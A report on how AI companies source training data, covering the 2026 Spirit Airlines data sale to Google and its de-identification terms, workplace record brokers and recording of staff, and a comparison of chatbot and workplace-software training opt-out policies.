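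Other software companies have since set their own limits. SAP (2026), the German maker of accounting and logistics software, published a policy on 27 April governing access to its systems, and complained that AI agents were generating enough traffic to overwhelm them. Techzine's *SAP blocks external AI agents, Salesforce and ServiceNow don't* reports that outside agents have to go through Joule, SAP's own assistant, which costs customers more. In October 2026, The Information's *Salesforce Customers Brace For New Fees to Use Claude in Its Apps* described Salesforce's plan to make companies register outside agents, a step towards charging for their use. These disputes are mostly about AI systems reading data rather than training on it, but a company that can charge for AI access to its customers' records has little reason to let a rival copy them for training.

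### Experts, invented offices and paid volunteers

Developers can also hire experts to write material about office work instead of using customers' conversations or buying whole archives. Braga put the market rate for text at $0.001 a word in 2024. At that rate, the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3 would cost about $11 billion. Commissioning new text is far more expensive. An accountant who earns $100 and writes 500 words an hour costs 20 cents a word. Expert writing therefore makes more sense for post-training, where 10,000 worked examples taking an hour each would cost $1 million. Experts know what a good answer looks like, but they tend to leave out the mistakes made in reaching it.

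Another way is to simulate a workplace. Ansari's micro1 sells "Roots", a mock holding company where agents practise financial tasks and manage complicated calendars. Futurism's *Whale Fall* relays a report that Anthropic was considering spending $1 billion in a year on training environments. A model can practise in an environment as often as the developer likes, and a fully invented one exposes nobody's secrets. But Surge AI buys real company data to build its environments, so simulated workplaces can increase the demand for private records rather than reduce it.

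Developers can also pay people for work they have already done, as Google offered to do with Android apps. In its invitation, Google promised to improve "developer tools and products" but mentioned AI only on a linked page. Nobody outside the pilot knows how much it offered to pay. In Columbia Journalism Review's *An AI company wanted to buy my reporting notes* (2026), a journalist describes being approached by a "data procurement worker". Reporting notes are highly realistic data, but they also contain things sources said in confidence, and the journalist cannot consent on their behalf.

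| Substitute | Cost | Realism | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid experts | High for each example | Good answers, but few mistakes or interruptions | Low risk, unless an expert reuses a real client's case |
| Invented workplaces | High to build, low for each attempt | Limited by what the designers think to include | Low risk if wholly invented, higher if built from real records |
| Paid volunteers | Varies, and buyers rarely publish prices | High, for the work people choose to hand over | The seller agrees, but others in the material may not have |

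### Did scarcity push firms towards emails and texts?

In June 2024 Tamay Besiroglu, one of the Epoch researchers who forecast that public text would run out, warned of "a serious bottleneck". In O'Brien's summary of the longer-term prediction, in *The AI gold rush is hitting a ‘bottleneck’ that could spell disaster* (2024), a shortage of new public writing would put pressure on companies to use private data "such as emails or text messages", or to rely on synthetic data.

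The prediction has held up well for work email, which brokers were seeking by 2026 and which made up much of the Spirit archive, but less well for texts. Reporters have mostly found developers buying workplace chat from Slack or Microsoft Teams rather than the messages people send to friends and family. Google denies training its foundation models on personal Gmail.

A shortage of public data seems to explain only part of the demand. Companies turned to private data before anyone had shown that the public supply was used up, and much of the demand is for training agents, which need a different kind of text. The brokers' pitches that WIRED reviewed described public data as exhausted, but brokers have an interest in saying so. Protege's chief executive, Bobby Samuels, also said that laboratories had scraped the entire internet, but that they now wanted "real interaction between people", which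 more web pages would not necessarily provide. Some of the trade also began before the prediction. Two months earlier, Reuters had reported that technology companies were quietly paying for material behind login screens, including chat logs.

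## How are workplace records bought and collected?

By 2026, buyers wanted a company's whole internal record, not just its chat logs. They wanted years of email, documents, tickets and code, with the connections between them intact. Some records come from companies that have closed, and others from operating companies that agree to sell a copy. Employers have also recorded their own staff at work, and AI developers have asked contractors to upload files from earlier jobs.

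### Closed startups and working companies

A startup that has run out of money has little reason to refuse an offer for its messages and files. It has no customers left to lose, and those records may be among the few things it still owns. Forbes reported on this trade in April 2026, naming cielo24, a video-captioning company, and SimpleClosure, a firm that helps startups shut down. When a startup closes without bankruptcy, usually no judge reviews the sale and nobody has to tell the staff. The owners and the buyer settle the terms in a private contract, so former employees may never learn that a model was trained on their messages.

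Brokers have also approached companies that are still operating, offering one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million, WIRED reported in autumn 2026. These companies have more to lose because they still need the trust of their customers and staff, and they can't easily get the files back if they regret the sale. Data companies respond to that worry by promising anonymity. Virtually all of them claimed to keep personally identifying information out of AI models, according to a WIRED passage included in *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails*, published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group. Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, EPIC's general counsel, told WIRED it was "not clear that anonymizing can fully get rid of privacy issues".

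Most of the published prices and spending totals, including those one-time fees, come from brokers, who benefit when companies believe their old files are valuable. The best-documented price is Google's $10 million bid for Spirit Airlines' internal records, because it appears in a court filing.

### The Spirit Airlines auction

Spirit, an American low-cost airline, filed for bankruptcy in August 2025 and stopped flying on 2 May 2026, eliminating roughly 17,000 jobs. In June the bankruptcy court approved rules for selling its assets, and on 14 August Spirit held an online auction for its internal data.

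Google first bid $5 million for Spirit Airlines' data, according to The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data*. The rival bidder, Mercor, a startup that runs a hiring platform and supplies AI developers with human-labelled data, offered slightly more, or $7 million if it could take the raw files and remove the identifying details with its own tools. CX Today's *Google’s Spirit Data Deal Raises $10MN Question* reports that Mercor later raised its offer for the raw files to $10 million. Google won at $10 million, and Spirit kept Mercor as the backup buyer at $7.5 million.

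Dylan Friesner, an investment banker working for Spirit, told the court that the airline had considered both the price of each bid in the auction and whether it came with a documented and acceptable process for de-identification, which means removing or altering details so that records no longer point to particular people. He said such factors could determine the outcome.

Mercor was willing to pay $2.5 million more if it could clean the data itself. The Next Web interpreted the bids as a sign that the raw archive was worth more than the cleaned one. That may be right, but the buyer also had to pay for the cleaning, so part of the difference could be what an outside firm charged.

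The best account of what was for sale is in PPC Land (2026), which went through the schedule attached to the sale agreement. The main items were these:

| Part of Spirit's records | For sale in August | Not for sale to Google |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and files | 100 million emails, 500 million Microsoft Teams records, 37.7 million stored documents | 15.8 million customer chats, 30.9 million call recordings |
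| Staff | 175,658 employee records going back to 1986, 3.4 million payroll records, 148,018 tax forms, 1.1 million time cards | No staff category of comparable size |
| Software | 516 code repositories with about 30 million lines, 372,585 recorded changes, 667,563 IT tickets | Website analytics |
| Flights and customers | 763,391 flights, 190 million booking records, 7.5 billion transactions | 97.5 million customer profiles, 50.2 million loyalty accounts, 2.5 million disability service requests |

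The list also included board presentations, merger papers and litigation files. Almost everything Spirit held back concerned customers, although Google was to receive de-identified booking records. The staff records covered about ten times as many people as lost their jobs in May, so most of those people had left the airline earlier, in some cases decades before language models were trained on office email.

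The archive is small for a pretraining dataset. If the average email has 200 tokens and the average Teams message has 20, the messages total about 30 billion tokens, or 0.2% of what Meta used for Llama 3. The Next Web attributes the archive's appeal to "a chain of consequence". A developer can trace a problem from the ticket to the fix, as with the login fault described earlier, and Spirit's records also show what happened to the flights.

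Trent Krupp, commenting on X, called the $10 million price "a steal" and put the market value at three to five times as much. He thought Mercor should have outbid Google and then sold the archive to several AI laboratories. That is one commenter's guess, but reselling would explain why a company that doesn't build leading models itself would want an airline's email. It would also make it hard for the seller and the staff to find out which models were trained on the archive.

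### 100 million emails or 1.9 billion?

The schedule filed in August lists 100 million emails in 80,000 accounts, dating from 2018. On 12 November, *Google entrena IA con 1.900 millones de correos de Spirit Airlines* (Qué!, 2026), a Spanish news report, gave the number of emails as 1.9 billion. Six days later, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) gave an estimate of 100 million.

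Either number is possible. Spread over 80,000 accounts and roughly eight years, 100 million emails is about three a week per account, and 1.9 billion is about eight a day. An active office worker easily gets eight a day, but many of the accounts must have belonged to people who left, or who worked on aircraft and seldom wrote emails. The two counts might also measure different things. If a manager writes to 19 people, for example, a system could count one email or 20 copies. The lower figure has the firmer source, the schedule attached to the sale agreement. The higher one is unconfirmed, and it's unclear whether the amount of distinct text changed at all.

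### Who removes the names?

When Google won the auction, a spokesperson told Bomey (2026), in *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*, "We will not receive any personal information from this dataset." A third party would scrub the files first. The August agreement set out how:

1. Spirit sends the files to a de-identification agent that Google has chosen or accepted.
2. The agent removes or changes details that could link a record to a particular consumer.
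3. Google may review the process and comment on it, and Spirit has to consider the comments in good faith.
4. The agent certifies, to Google's reasonable satisfaction, that the result meets the standard in California's privacy law and, for medical information, the federal health-privacy standard.
5. Google receives the files, having paid for the cleaning on top of the $10 million.

The Next Web calls this normal commercial drafting and notes that it is not an independent audit. Google had some reason to want thorough cleaning, because personal data in a model could expose it to lawsuits and bad publicity. But heavy cleaning makes the records less useful, and Google was paying the firm that did the cleaning.

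The agent also had to clean the files "while preserving referential integrity across the data set", which means that links between records still work. Suppose Dana, from the earlier example, had worked at Spirit, and the agent replaced her name with "Employee 2231" everywhere. One email shows that Employee 2231 is off for surgery until the 20th, the time cards show the same absence, and the payroll file lists her salary. A former colleague who remembers when Dana was away could find out what she earned. Giving her a different code in each file would prevent that, but a developer could then no longer tell that the person who reported a fault also approved the repair.

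Experts disagree about whether linked records can ever be anonymous. Alan Chapell, a privacy lawyer who chairs the board of the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry body, noticed that Google seemed to argue both sides. In two competition cases it had resisted giving search data to rivals, arguing that such data is, in his summary, "all but impossible to truly anonymize". The August agreement allowed Google to pass Spirit's cleaned records to other companies that accepted the same restrictions. PPC Land found no limit on how many times the records could change hands and no duty to disclose who received them. These terms weaken any argument that the cases differ because Google controls what happens to Spirit's records but would have to trust its rivals with search data.

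### How the flight attendants changed the deal

The Association of Flight Attendants-CWA, a union representing Spirit's cabin crew, objected to the deal within days of The Next Web's observation in August that a defunct company "has nobody left to object". The union argued that the deal's protections were designed for consumers, although most of the sensitive data concerned employees. According to *‘Adding insult to injury’* (Hong, 2026), it told the court that "the employee data is far more confidential than the customer data", yet received far less protection.

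The dispute was over whether the agreement protected employees' data. The agreement excluded information associated with a "consumer", along with anything else that data protection law treats as personal. Employees are not obviously consumers of their employer's services, and American law protects staff data unevenly. California's privacy law counts any resident of the state as a consumer, including staff, but Spirit was based in Florida. Google said it had "no interest" in receiving identifying information about employees or anyone else, but the union wanted that assurance written into the contract.

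It wanted all flight attendant data left out of the sale, according to AirlineGeeks' *Flight Attendants Oppose Sale of Spirit’s Data to Google*, but did not ask the court to stop the sale. ch-aviation (2026) reported that the court moved the approval hearing from 19 August to 9 September. By October the date had moved again, to the 14th, according to MediaPost's *Google, Spirit Face Congressional Pushback Over Data Sale* (2026).

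On 1 October, during the delay, EPIC and Professor Seema Patel filed an amicus brief, a submission from someone who is not a party to the case, arguing that the agreement did not clearly protect employee data. Lawyers from Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic represented them. A week later, 121 members of Congress asked Google and Spirit to halt the deal. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers warn Google could expose Spirit Airlines data*, quotes their concern that "conventional de-identification safeguards may not be sufficient" in the context of modern AI.

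The court also had a report from a consumer privacy ombudsman, an official whom American bankruptcy courts can appoint when a company wants to sell its customers' personal details. Ars Technica's *Flight attendants freaked out that Google is buying tons of Spirit employee* (2026) had described the ombudsman as overseeing the removal of identifying information. Law360's *Spirit's Data Sale To Google Protects Consumers, Court Told* summarises the October report, in which the ombudsman found that Spirit and Google had taken "consequential steps" to protect consumers. This finding did little to answer the union's complaint, which was about the treatment of employees.

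Google and Spirit filed a revised agreement on 9 November, and the flight attendants and other unions dropped their objections. Association of Flight Attendants-CWA's *AFA Wins Data Privacy Protections for Former Spirit Flight Attendants* (2026) called the result "an historic win for worker privacy protections". Smalley lists the main terms:

- Google will not receive employees' health and medical data, drug and alcohol test results, safety and disciplinary records, or identification documents.
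- An independent assessor, chosen in collaboration with the union, will review the de-identification.
- Google may not try to re-identify anyone.

Airways' *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data* reports that the revised agreement excluded the customer list and personal data, and that Google must keep the records confidential. To guard against late changes, the union made its withdrawal conditional on a court order that substantially matched the agreed terms.

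The independent review is the biggest improvement on the August version, in which Google made the final decision on whether the cleaning was good enough. How much it helps depends on what the assessor examines. Smalley describes a review of the de-identified data, while Airways describes a review of the cleaning firm's assessment of the risk that someone could identify a passenger or employee. An assessor who only reads the firm's assessment could miss the same risks the firm missed.

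The union did not get everything it asked for. Smalley still counts the emails and the half-billion Teams messages as part of the sale, and the revised process is still meant to preserve links among the remaining records. A folder of drug test results is easy to exclude, but if a supervisor mentions someone's failed test in an email, software or a person has to read the email to find it.

Judge Sean H. Lane approved the sale on 17 November and found that the procedures complied with data protection law. A week earlier, Shepardson (2026) had reported in *Google agrees to additional privacy protections in Spirit Airlines data sale* that the agreement with the union cleared the way. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy startup Cloaked, warned Smalley that every time anyone copies, licenses or breaches a dataset like this, "someone always finds an opening". His company sells privacy tools, but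 the concern is reasonable because Google's promise would not bind a thief who stole the files.

### What can a bankrupt company sell?

Spirit sold the data under section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which allows a bankrupt company to sell assets with a court's approval. Buyers like these sales because they can buy an asset "free and clear" of most claims against the seller. If a bank had lent Spirit money against its software, for instance, the bank could claim a share of the $10 million but could not claim the code from Google.

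The process is also quick. Spirit filed its notice of the auction result at 10 p.m. on Friday 14 August, and objections were due at 4 p.m. on Monday. Someone who worked for the airline in 2019 would have had one weekend to find out that the company was selling old staff email and write to a judge in New York. The union met the deadline because it was already following the case.

A company can only sell what it owns, even when the buyer takes the records free and clear. A corporate inbox is full of other people's material, such as suppliers' price lists, draft contracts and manuals for software that the company rented. Law360's *Spirit Data Sale To Google Draws Objection From Springshot* reports that Springshot, a software company, filed a limited objection because some of the data might be its intellectual property. Springshot knew about the sale, but a small caterer that had emailed Spirit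 a confidential quote probably didn't.

Google signed a confidentiality agreement with Spirit on 18 June, which gave it about eight weeks to examine the data before the auction. But one person spending a minute on each of 100 million emails would need about 190 years of nonstop work. In practice, a buyer relies on the seller's description and a list of categories to leave out, and hopes that anyone with a claim comes forward before the judge rules.

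The contract gave Google little recourse against Spirit. Spirit promised that it owned the assets and had authority to sell them, but once the sale closed, that promise lapsed and Google could bring only claims of fraud. Spirit sold the data "as is", without promising that its use would not infringe anyone's rights. These terms are ordinary in a bankruptcy sale, since the seller will soon have no money to pay damages. They leave the risk with the buyer, which may be one reason the price was low.

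The August agreement also let Spirit sell its customer list, including each traveller's annual spending, to hospitality and travel companies. Other bankrupt companies have tried to sell far more sensitive data. California's attorney general opposed the sale of Californians' genetic information in the bankruptcy of 23andMe, the DNA-testing company.

Even so, Spirit's sale was unusually open. Anyone could read the contract, outsiders could object, and a judge had to explain the decision. The buyer of a defunct startup's Slack history typically has only the seller's word that the company had the right to sell it.

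### Recording staff, and contractors' old files

An archive contains what people sent and saved. It might include a corrected invoice that an accountant emailed, but not which figures she checked or which menu she opened to fix the mistake. Developers who want agents to operate ordinary software also need those steps, and one way to get them is to record people while they work.

In 2026, Meta collected workplace data from its own employees in a programme that reportedly logged their keystrokes and recorded their screens. According to The Next Web, it paused the programme after a staff revolt. Because Meta employs the people it recorded, it doesn't have to worry about whether a seller has the right to sell the data. But its staff have much more leverage than the former staff of a bankrupt airline, because they can complain to their managers, talk to reporters or resign, and Meta depends on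 skilled engineers.

Screen recording also captures messages from people who never worked on the task. A colleague's message about a sick child may appear in the corner of the screen while an engineer fixes a bug. An employer can ask its own staff to agree to recording, but it can't ask everyone who writes to them. Keystroke logs will also include passwords unless something filters them out.

Developers have also gone directly to individual workers. WIRED reported in January 2026 that OpenAI and Handshake AI, a company that recruits people to produce training data, were asking contractors to upload real work from past and current jobs. The companies wanted original files, such as spreadsheets or slide decks, and told contractors to remove confidential and personal details first.

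This channel gives the developer the least assurance about ownership. Someone who built a financial model at a bank usually doesn't own it, because employment contracts tend to give the employer the rights to whatever staff produce and often forbid them to share it. A freelance designer, however, may well own an old project. The developer cannot easily distinguish these cases, and the contractor who decides what counts as confidential is paid to hand the file over. If the bank later finds its model in a training set, it can sue the contractor, who probably has less money and weaker legal representation than anyone else involved.

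### Who should decide?

Sellers have a good case that the records belong to the company. A bankrupt airline may sell its engines, and its managers have a duty to raise what they can for its creditors. *AI Companies Find Value in Bankrupt Companies* (2026), an article by the law firm Patterson Belknap, describes the Spirit data as including records of aircraft operations, revenue and corporate finance. Few people have a personal stake in a spare-parts inventory, and selling one to an AI developer seems no worse than selling it to another airline. Without a buyer, much of this material would probably be deleted.

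However, the company's creditors include its unpaid staff. Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, told Hong that staff were still waiting for accrued vacation and sick pay, and that selling their data was "adding insult to injury". Even if the staff were paid ahead of the lenders and received all $10 million from the sale, an equal split among 17,000 people would come to only about $590 each.

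The workers' case rests on consent. CWA, the flight attendants' parent union, quotes Nelson as saying, "We did not and do not consent." Employers can answer that staff have never had a veto over work email. When one airline takes over another, it gets the other's email accounts without asking the crews.

That answer leaves out how the buyer uses the emails. An airline that takes over a rival uses the old emails to keep flying the same routes and paying the same people, which is roughly why the staff wrote them. Training a model that may serve any company is a different use, which a flight attendant explaining a missed shift in 2019 could not have expected. This objection is much weaker for maintenance logs or fare tables. A rule could let companies sell operational records freely but require the agreement of staff or their representatives for personal correspondence. That would give developers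 much of what they want, though it would break some of the links between records that make the archive valuable.

The November terms came close to that for one group of workers. Law360's *Union In Uncharted Territory With Spirit Data Deal Objection* reports that experts saw the dispute as a chance for unions to influence employee privacy standards at an early stage. When a startup closes and sells its Slack history, its staff rarely have a union to object for them or a hearing at which to object.

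## Which platforms train on their users' data, and who can refuse?

Chatbot users can usually opt out of training without going through a union or a court, because most of the big AI companies provide a setting that takes about a minute to change. It is harder to know what the setting leaves out. It may not cover earlier conversations, chats the user rated with a thumbs-down, or their employer's files.

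### The terms in late 2026

The table is based on the companies' own pages, including OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Atlassian's *Data contribution settings*. The entries for Meta and Microsoft come from the policies that King and colleagues read in May 2025, and the terms may have changed since.

| Product | What the company trains on | Default | Who is exempt | How long it keeps the data | How to refuse |
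|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Chats, images, files | On | Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces; the API | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Chats, coding sessions | User has to choose | Work, government and education plans; the API | Up to 5 years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | Privacy settings |
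| Gemini (Google) | Chats, files, screenshots; audio only if the user agrees | On for adults | Work and school accounts; under-18s unless they turn it on | 18 months; up to 3 years for chats that staff review | Turn off "Keep activity" |
| Meta AI | Chats, posts, photos and captions, but not private messages | On | No exemption stated for teenagers | As long as Meta needs it | No clear route |
| Microsoft Copilot (personal) | Chats, voice, images, Bing and MSN activity, but not the contents of uploaded files | On | Signed-in under-18s | Not indefinitely | Opt-out available |
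| GitHub Copilot | Prompts, suggestions, code near the cursor | On | Business and Enterprise plans; students and teachers with free Pro accounts | No period in the announcement | Privacy settings |
| Jira and Confluence (Atlassian) | Text of pages and tickets; metadata | Text on for Free and Standard, off for Premium and Enterprise; metadata on for all | Government bodies; some health and finance customers | Text removed within 30 days of a refusal; general patterns kept up to 7 years | An administrator can refuse for text; only Enterprise can refuse for metadata |

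The API is the interface that other companies' software uses to access a model. Slack is not in the table because it says it does not train generative models on customer data.

GitHub's and Google's defaults apply in Europe too. Both companies rely on legitimate interests, a ground in European data protection law that lets a company use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on people. Europeans can still object. Google asks for consent before using voice recordings, but it trains on the transcripts of spoken chats under the ordinary setting.

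### How the terms changed

Anthropic used to train on consumers' conversations only if they had explicitly agreed. On 28 August 2025, it announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* that it would ask everyone on its Free, Pro and Max plans to decide whether to allow training. Existing users saw a pop-up, and new users chose at signup. Anthropic first planned to apply the policy from 28 September, then moved the date to 8 October, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. After that date, users had to choose before they could continue using Claude. If they agreed, Anthropic would also keep their chats for five years instead of 30 days.

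King and colleagues describe this as a change from opt-in to opt-out, while Anthropic describes it as giving users a choice. Both descriptions have some merit. Users should see the question before they are enrolled, but someone hurrying back to an unfinished conversation may accept the default setting. The terms also cover old chats that a user resumes, so asking one more question in a conversation from 2024 can make that conversation available for training.

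GitHub's change was more abrupt. Until March 2026, according to Classmethod's *I checked the settings since interaction data from GitHub Copilot Free/Pro/Pro+* (2026), the company had clearly stated that it would not train on data from any Copilot plan. On 25 March it gave individual users 30 days' notice that it would start unless they opted out. heise's *Only with opt-out* reports that students and teachers with free Pro accounts were exempt. People who had already turned off an older product-improvement setting stayed opted out, and GitHub said that an opt-out would also bind Microsoft and GitHub's sister companies. One reason GitHub gave for the change was that the approach "aligns with established industry practices".

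Programmers were likely to worry most about private repositories, which only invited people can open. GitHub says it does not train on private code "at rest", meaning code stored there. But when a programmer opens a file and asks Copilot for help, the tool sends some of the surrounding code to the model, and GitHub may train on that code. A busy programmer could work through much of a private project this way in a few months, so excluding the stored copy protects the code less than it seems to.

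Atlassian's change affects organisations rather than individuals. Companies use its Jira software to track tasks and its Confluence software to write internal documents. It had previously analysed a customer's data only to improve that customer's own service. From 17 August 2026 it began using the data to improve its products for everyone, and it gave administrators about three months to review the settings. Atlassian's *Data contribution FAQs* divide the data into two kinds:

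- In-app data is what people write, such as the text of a Confluence page, comments on a Jira ticket, and even the names of custom emoji.
- Metadata includes measurements, such as how complex a page is, and phrases that many customers use, such as "vacation policy".

Every Atlassian customer can refuse to share in-app data, but only those on the Enterprise plan can refuse to share metadata. Farrier (2026) asked in *Premium customers*, a post on Atlassian's forum, whether a Premium customer could opt out of sharing metadata without upgrading. In a statement in UC Today's *Atlassian Ties AI Data Collection Controls to Subscription Tier*, Atlassian stressed that all customers could "fully opt out" of sharing in-app data, which did not answer Farrier's question.

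A page's complexity score is less sensitive than the common phrases, some of which Atlassian takes from what customers' staff search for and say to Rovo, its AI assistant. It discards rare phrases that might be unique to one customer, which should remove something like "Hallam price correction". It also removes names and email addresses and combines the data before using it. These safeguards seem reasonable, but small firms have to trust them because, unlike large firms, they can't refuse to share the data.

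An organisation's default settings also depend on its most expensive plan, even if that plan is a free trial. A firm with Standard Confluence that tries out Premium Jira gets the Premium default, so Atlassian does not use its text unless the firm agrees. When the trial ends, the firm has 30 days to check its settings. Schools and universities are included, even those run by governments, but other government bodies are excluded. Staff and students cannot make the choice unless they are administrators.

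### Reading 28 policies

Before most of the 2026 changes, King and colleagues at Stanford University studied how six American companies described their use of chats: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By some estimates, these companies had nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. The researchers collected 28 documents by following links from each company's main privacy policy and creating accounts to find any other policies that a new user would see.

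The researchers then labelled passages by hand, using categories based mostly on California's consumer privacy law. The categories included what data a company collects, how long it keeps the data and whether it uses the data for training. A second team member reviewed each person's labels. The team did not use language models because of the risk of errors.

All six companies appeared to train on chats by default. For Amazon, the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot, because its privacy policy didn't mention AI training. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from users' chats before training. Four companies appeared to train on children's chats, though Google did so only if teenagers opted in. The researchers inferred this for Amazon, Meta and OpenAI because those companies accept users aged 13 and over and state no separate rule for teenagers.

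The information was also scattered, and a user would have had to read at least six documents to learn how OpenAI used their chats. Companies often email customers about changes to the main policy but not about changes to the linked pages, where much of the detail was.

The study shows what companies told their users, which may differ from what they did. The researchers acknowledge, for example, that a company could filter out personal details without mentioning it. They also describe Google as offering no clear way to opt out, but their summary table lists it as offering one. Google's current notice explains how to refuse.

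King and colleagues conclude that companies have created two tiers, in which businesses get privacy by default and the public has to ask for it. That fairly describes the chatbot companies, though the public tier includes some paying users, since OpenAI trains by default on the chats of ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers. Atlassian is an exception, because small businesses on its cheaper plans also have to opt out.

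### How much does the default matter?

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, of whom 250 object to training on their chats, 150 are happy to help, and 600 never open the settings. The company can train on 750 people's chats if users have to opt out, but only 150 if they have to opt in. The users' preferences are the same in both cases, so the default alone accounts for the fivefold difference.

The size of the silent group therefore matters a great deal, but there is little direct evidence of it for chatbots. King and colleagues cite general research showing that most people keep the defaults, especially when they can't see the effects. They did not measure how many chatbot users refuse, and the companies' policies don't give refusal rates. Anthropic must have useful figures, since it asked its existing users the same question with the same deadline. Publishing the share who agreed would show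 how people respond when they cannot ignore the choice.

The wording of a setting could also affect whether users refuse. King and colleagues criticise OpenAI's label, "Improve the model for everyone", because it makes refusing seem selfish. The same setting could be labelled "Let OpenAI train on my chats". The current label is accurate, but it mentions the benefit and leaves out what the user gives up.

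Some companies also take features away from users who refuse. Turning off "Keep activity" in Gemini disconnects Gmail, Google Drive and other Workspace apps, and disables the experimental agent that carries out tasks in a browser. Someone who wants Gemini to search their inbox therefore has to allow training on their chats. Google needs to save some information for these features to work, but it could do so without training on that information. GitHub says that people who refuse keep all of Copilot's features.

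Refusing can also take several steps. OpenAI has separate settings for voice conversations and for the software environments that its programming tool, Codex, works in. Opting out through the company's privacy portal doesn't change the Codex setting. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved users access for sensitive cybersecurity work. If they use a personal account, OpenAI may train on those sessions even if they have turned off training in the main setting. It says this helps it strengthen safeguards against misuse.

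Companies have an argument for collecting data by default. Microsoft says that more diverse conversations help its models serve regional languages and cultures. If only enthusiasts opted in, speakers of less common languages might contribute too little for the models to improve. But a company could ask those speakers directly, or pay them, and the need for diverse data doesn't justify making the opt-out setting hard to find. King and colleagues recommend that lawmakers require opt-in consent.

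### Work files in personal accounts

OpenAI's exemption for business customers covers only the business's own workspace. If Tom pastes Priya's email about Hallam's prices into his personal ChatGPT account, OpenAI treats the conversation like any other consumer chat. Even if his employer pays for business accounts, it cannot change the settings on his personal account or delete the conversation, and it probably doesn't know the conversation exists.

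OpenAI may also train on files that people upload to personal accounts, while Microsoft excludes the contents of uploaded files. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company does not train on raw files that Claude reads through a connection to a service such as Google Drive, but may train on text that the user copies from them into the chat. It may also train on data from Claude for Chrome, which lets the model work inside a web browser. An employee who uses Claude for Chrome on a personal plan while logged in to the firm's customer database could be sharing customer records without pasting anything.

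GitHub partly closes this gap by excluding data from Business and Enterprise accounts and from repositories that belong to its Enterprise customers. A programmer who uses a personal Copilot plan on such a repository should therefore be covered. Basing the exemption on the code as well as the person suits the problem better, because the secrets at stake are the employer's. This would be hard to do for chatbots, because pasted text isn't labeled with its owner.

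Employers mostly rely on rules instead. Washington State University, for example, bans unapproved personal Copilot plans, but such a rule depends on staff knowing which plan they are using. Staff who use a personal account can reduce the risk with a temporary chat (Anthropic calls its version incognito), which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all say they do not use for ordinary model training. The employer's data still leaves the organization, and OpenAI may keep a temporary chat for 30 days for safety purposes, while Google keeps one for 72 hours.

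### What happens to data already collected?

Chatbot companies differ in what they do with a user's earlier chats after the user turns off training.

When a user opts out at Anthropic, the company stops using both her old and new conversations in future training. The old ones remain in models already trained and in training runs under way. At OpenAI, opting out covers only new conversations, so she would also have to delete the old ones. OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days, unless it has already separated them from her account and removed identifying details, or has to keep them for legal or security reasons. GitHub says only that it stops collecting data from the moment a user opts out.

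Google's setting also applies only to future chats. Maya can delete the earlier ones, except those that human reviewers have already seen. Gemini also lets her import her chat history from other AI companies. If "Keep activity" is on, Google may train on the imported chats, even if she refused training at the company they came from.

Atlassian promises considerably more in *Understand data contribution*: it will remove a customer's text from its training datasets within 30 days of a refusal, and it will retrain any models that learned from that text. For up to seven years, it may keep general patterns that it can no longer link to a customer. Only retraining changes the model itself. Retraining is probably much easier for the models behind a search box than for a large chatbot, where repeating all of pretraining because one user objected would be extremely expensive.

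Opting out has other exceptions. If a user rates an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation even when the main setting is off, and Anthropic keeps rated conversations for five years. Anthropic may also use chats that its safety systems flag to train the models that detect misuse, even if the user has opted out, and it can keep those chats for two years. This addresses the problem that people misusing a product have the most reason to opt out. But the systems sometimes flag harmless conversations, and the people who wrote them can't refuse this use.

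### Was Gmail training on everyone's email?

The viral claim about Gmail described earlier came from a post by the YouTuber Dave Jones on 20 November 2025. The post reached 7.9 million viewers, according to PPC Land's *Gmail denies changing AI data settings amid user privacy backlash*. The same day, the security company Malwarebytes published a guide in which it warned that "AI training may continue" unless readers turned off Gmail's "smart features" in two places.

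Malwarebytes corrected its guide, *Gmail can read your emails and attachments to power “smart features”* (2025), two days after publishing it. In the corrected version, Malwarebytes explains that the features scan messages to filter spam, sort mail and suggest wording, and that Google had rewritten and moved the settings without changing what they did. Google's new wording was vague, and "smart" sounded like AI. Malwarebytes also noted that some users had found the settings already on, although Google's help page listed them as off by default.

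The easiest way to tell a product feature from a training clause is to check who benefits from the data. A feature uses a user's email to do something for that user, such as sorting their inbox, while a training clause lets the company use it to improve the product for other people, often with phrases like "develop our models" or "for all customers". Atlassian was already analysing customers' tickets and pages when its terms changed in August 2026 to let it use the same data to improve the product for other customers.

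It also helps to check which data and which models the clause covers. Google's *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet* says that the company may use people's clicks, such as rejecting a spelling suggestion, to improve spelling and autocomplete for everyone after anonymising or combining them. However, Google says it does not train Gemini on users' messages without permission.

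People can give that permission without fully realising it. In January 2026 Google launched Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini answer questions using a person's Gmail, photos and other accounts. It is off until the user connects an app. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, described asking Gemini for his minivan's number plate, which it found in a photo. He said Google filters personal details from prompts and answers before training on them, but does not train "directly" on the inbox or photo library.

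The word "directly" matters because, according to Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps*, the company also trains on summaries, excerpts and inferences from the emails Gemini used to answer if "Keep activity" is on. An excerpt of a short email can be the whole message. The page lists training generative AI models "for everyone" among the uses of connected data. Disconnecting Gmail does not delete what Gemini has already saved, and Google can keep training on that data until the user deletes it.

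## What does European law allow?

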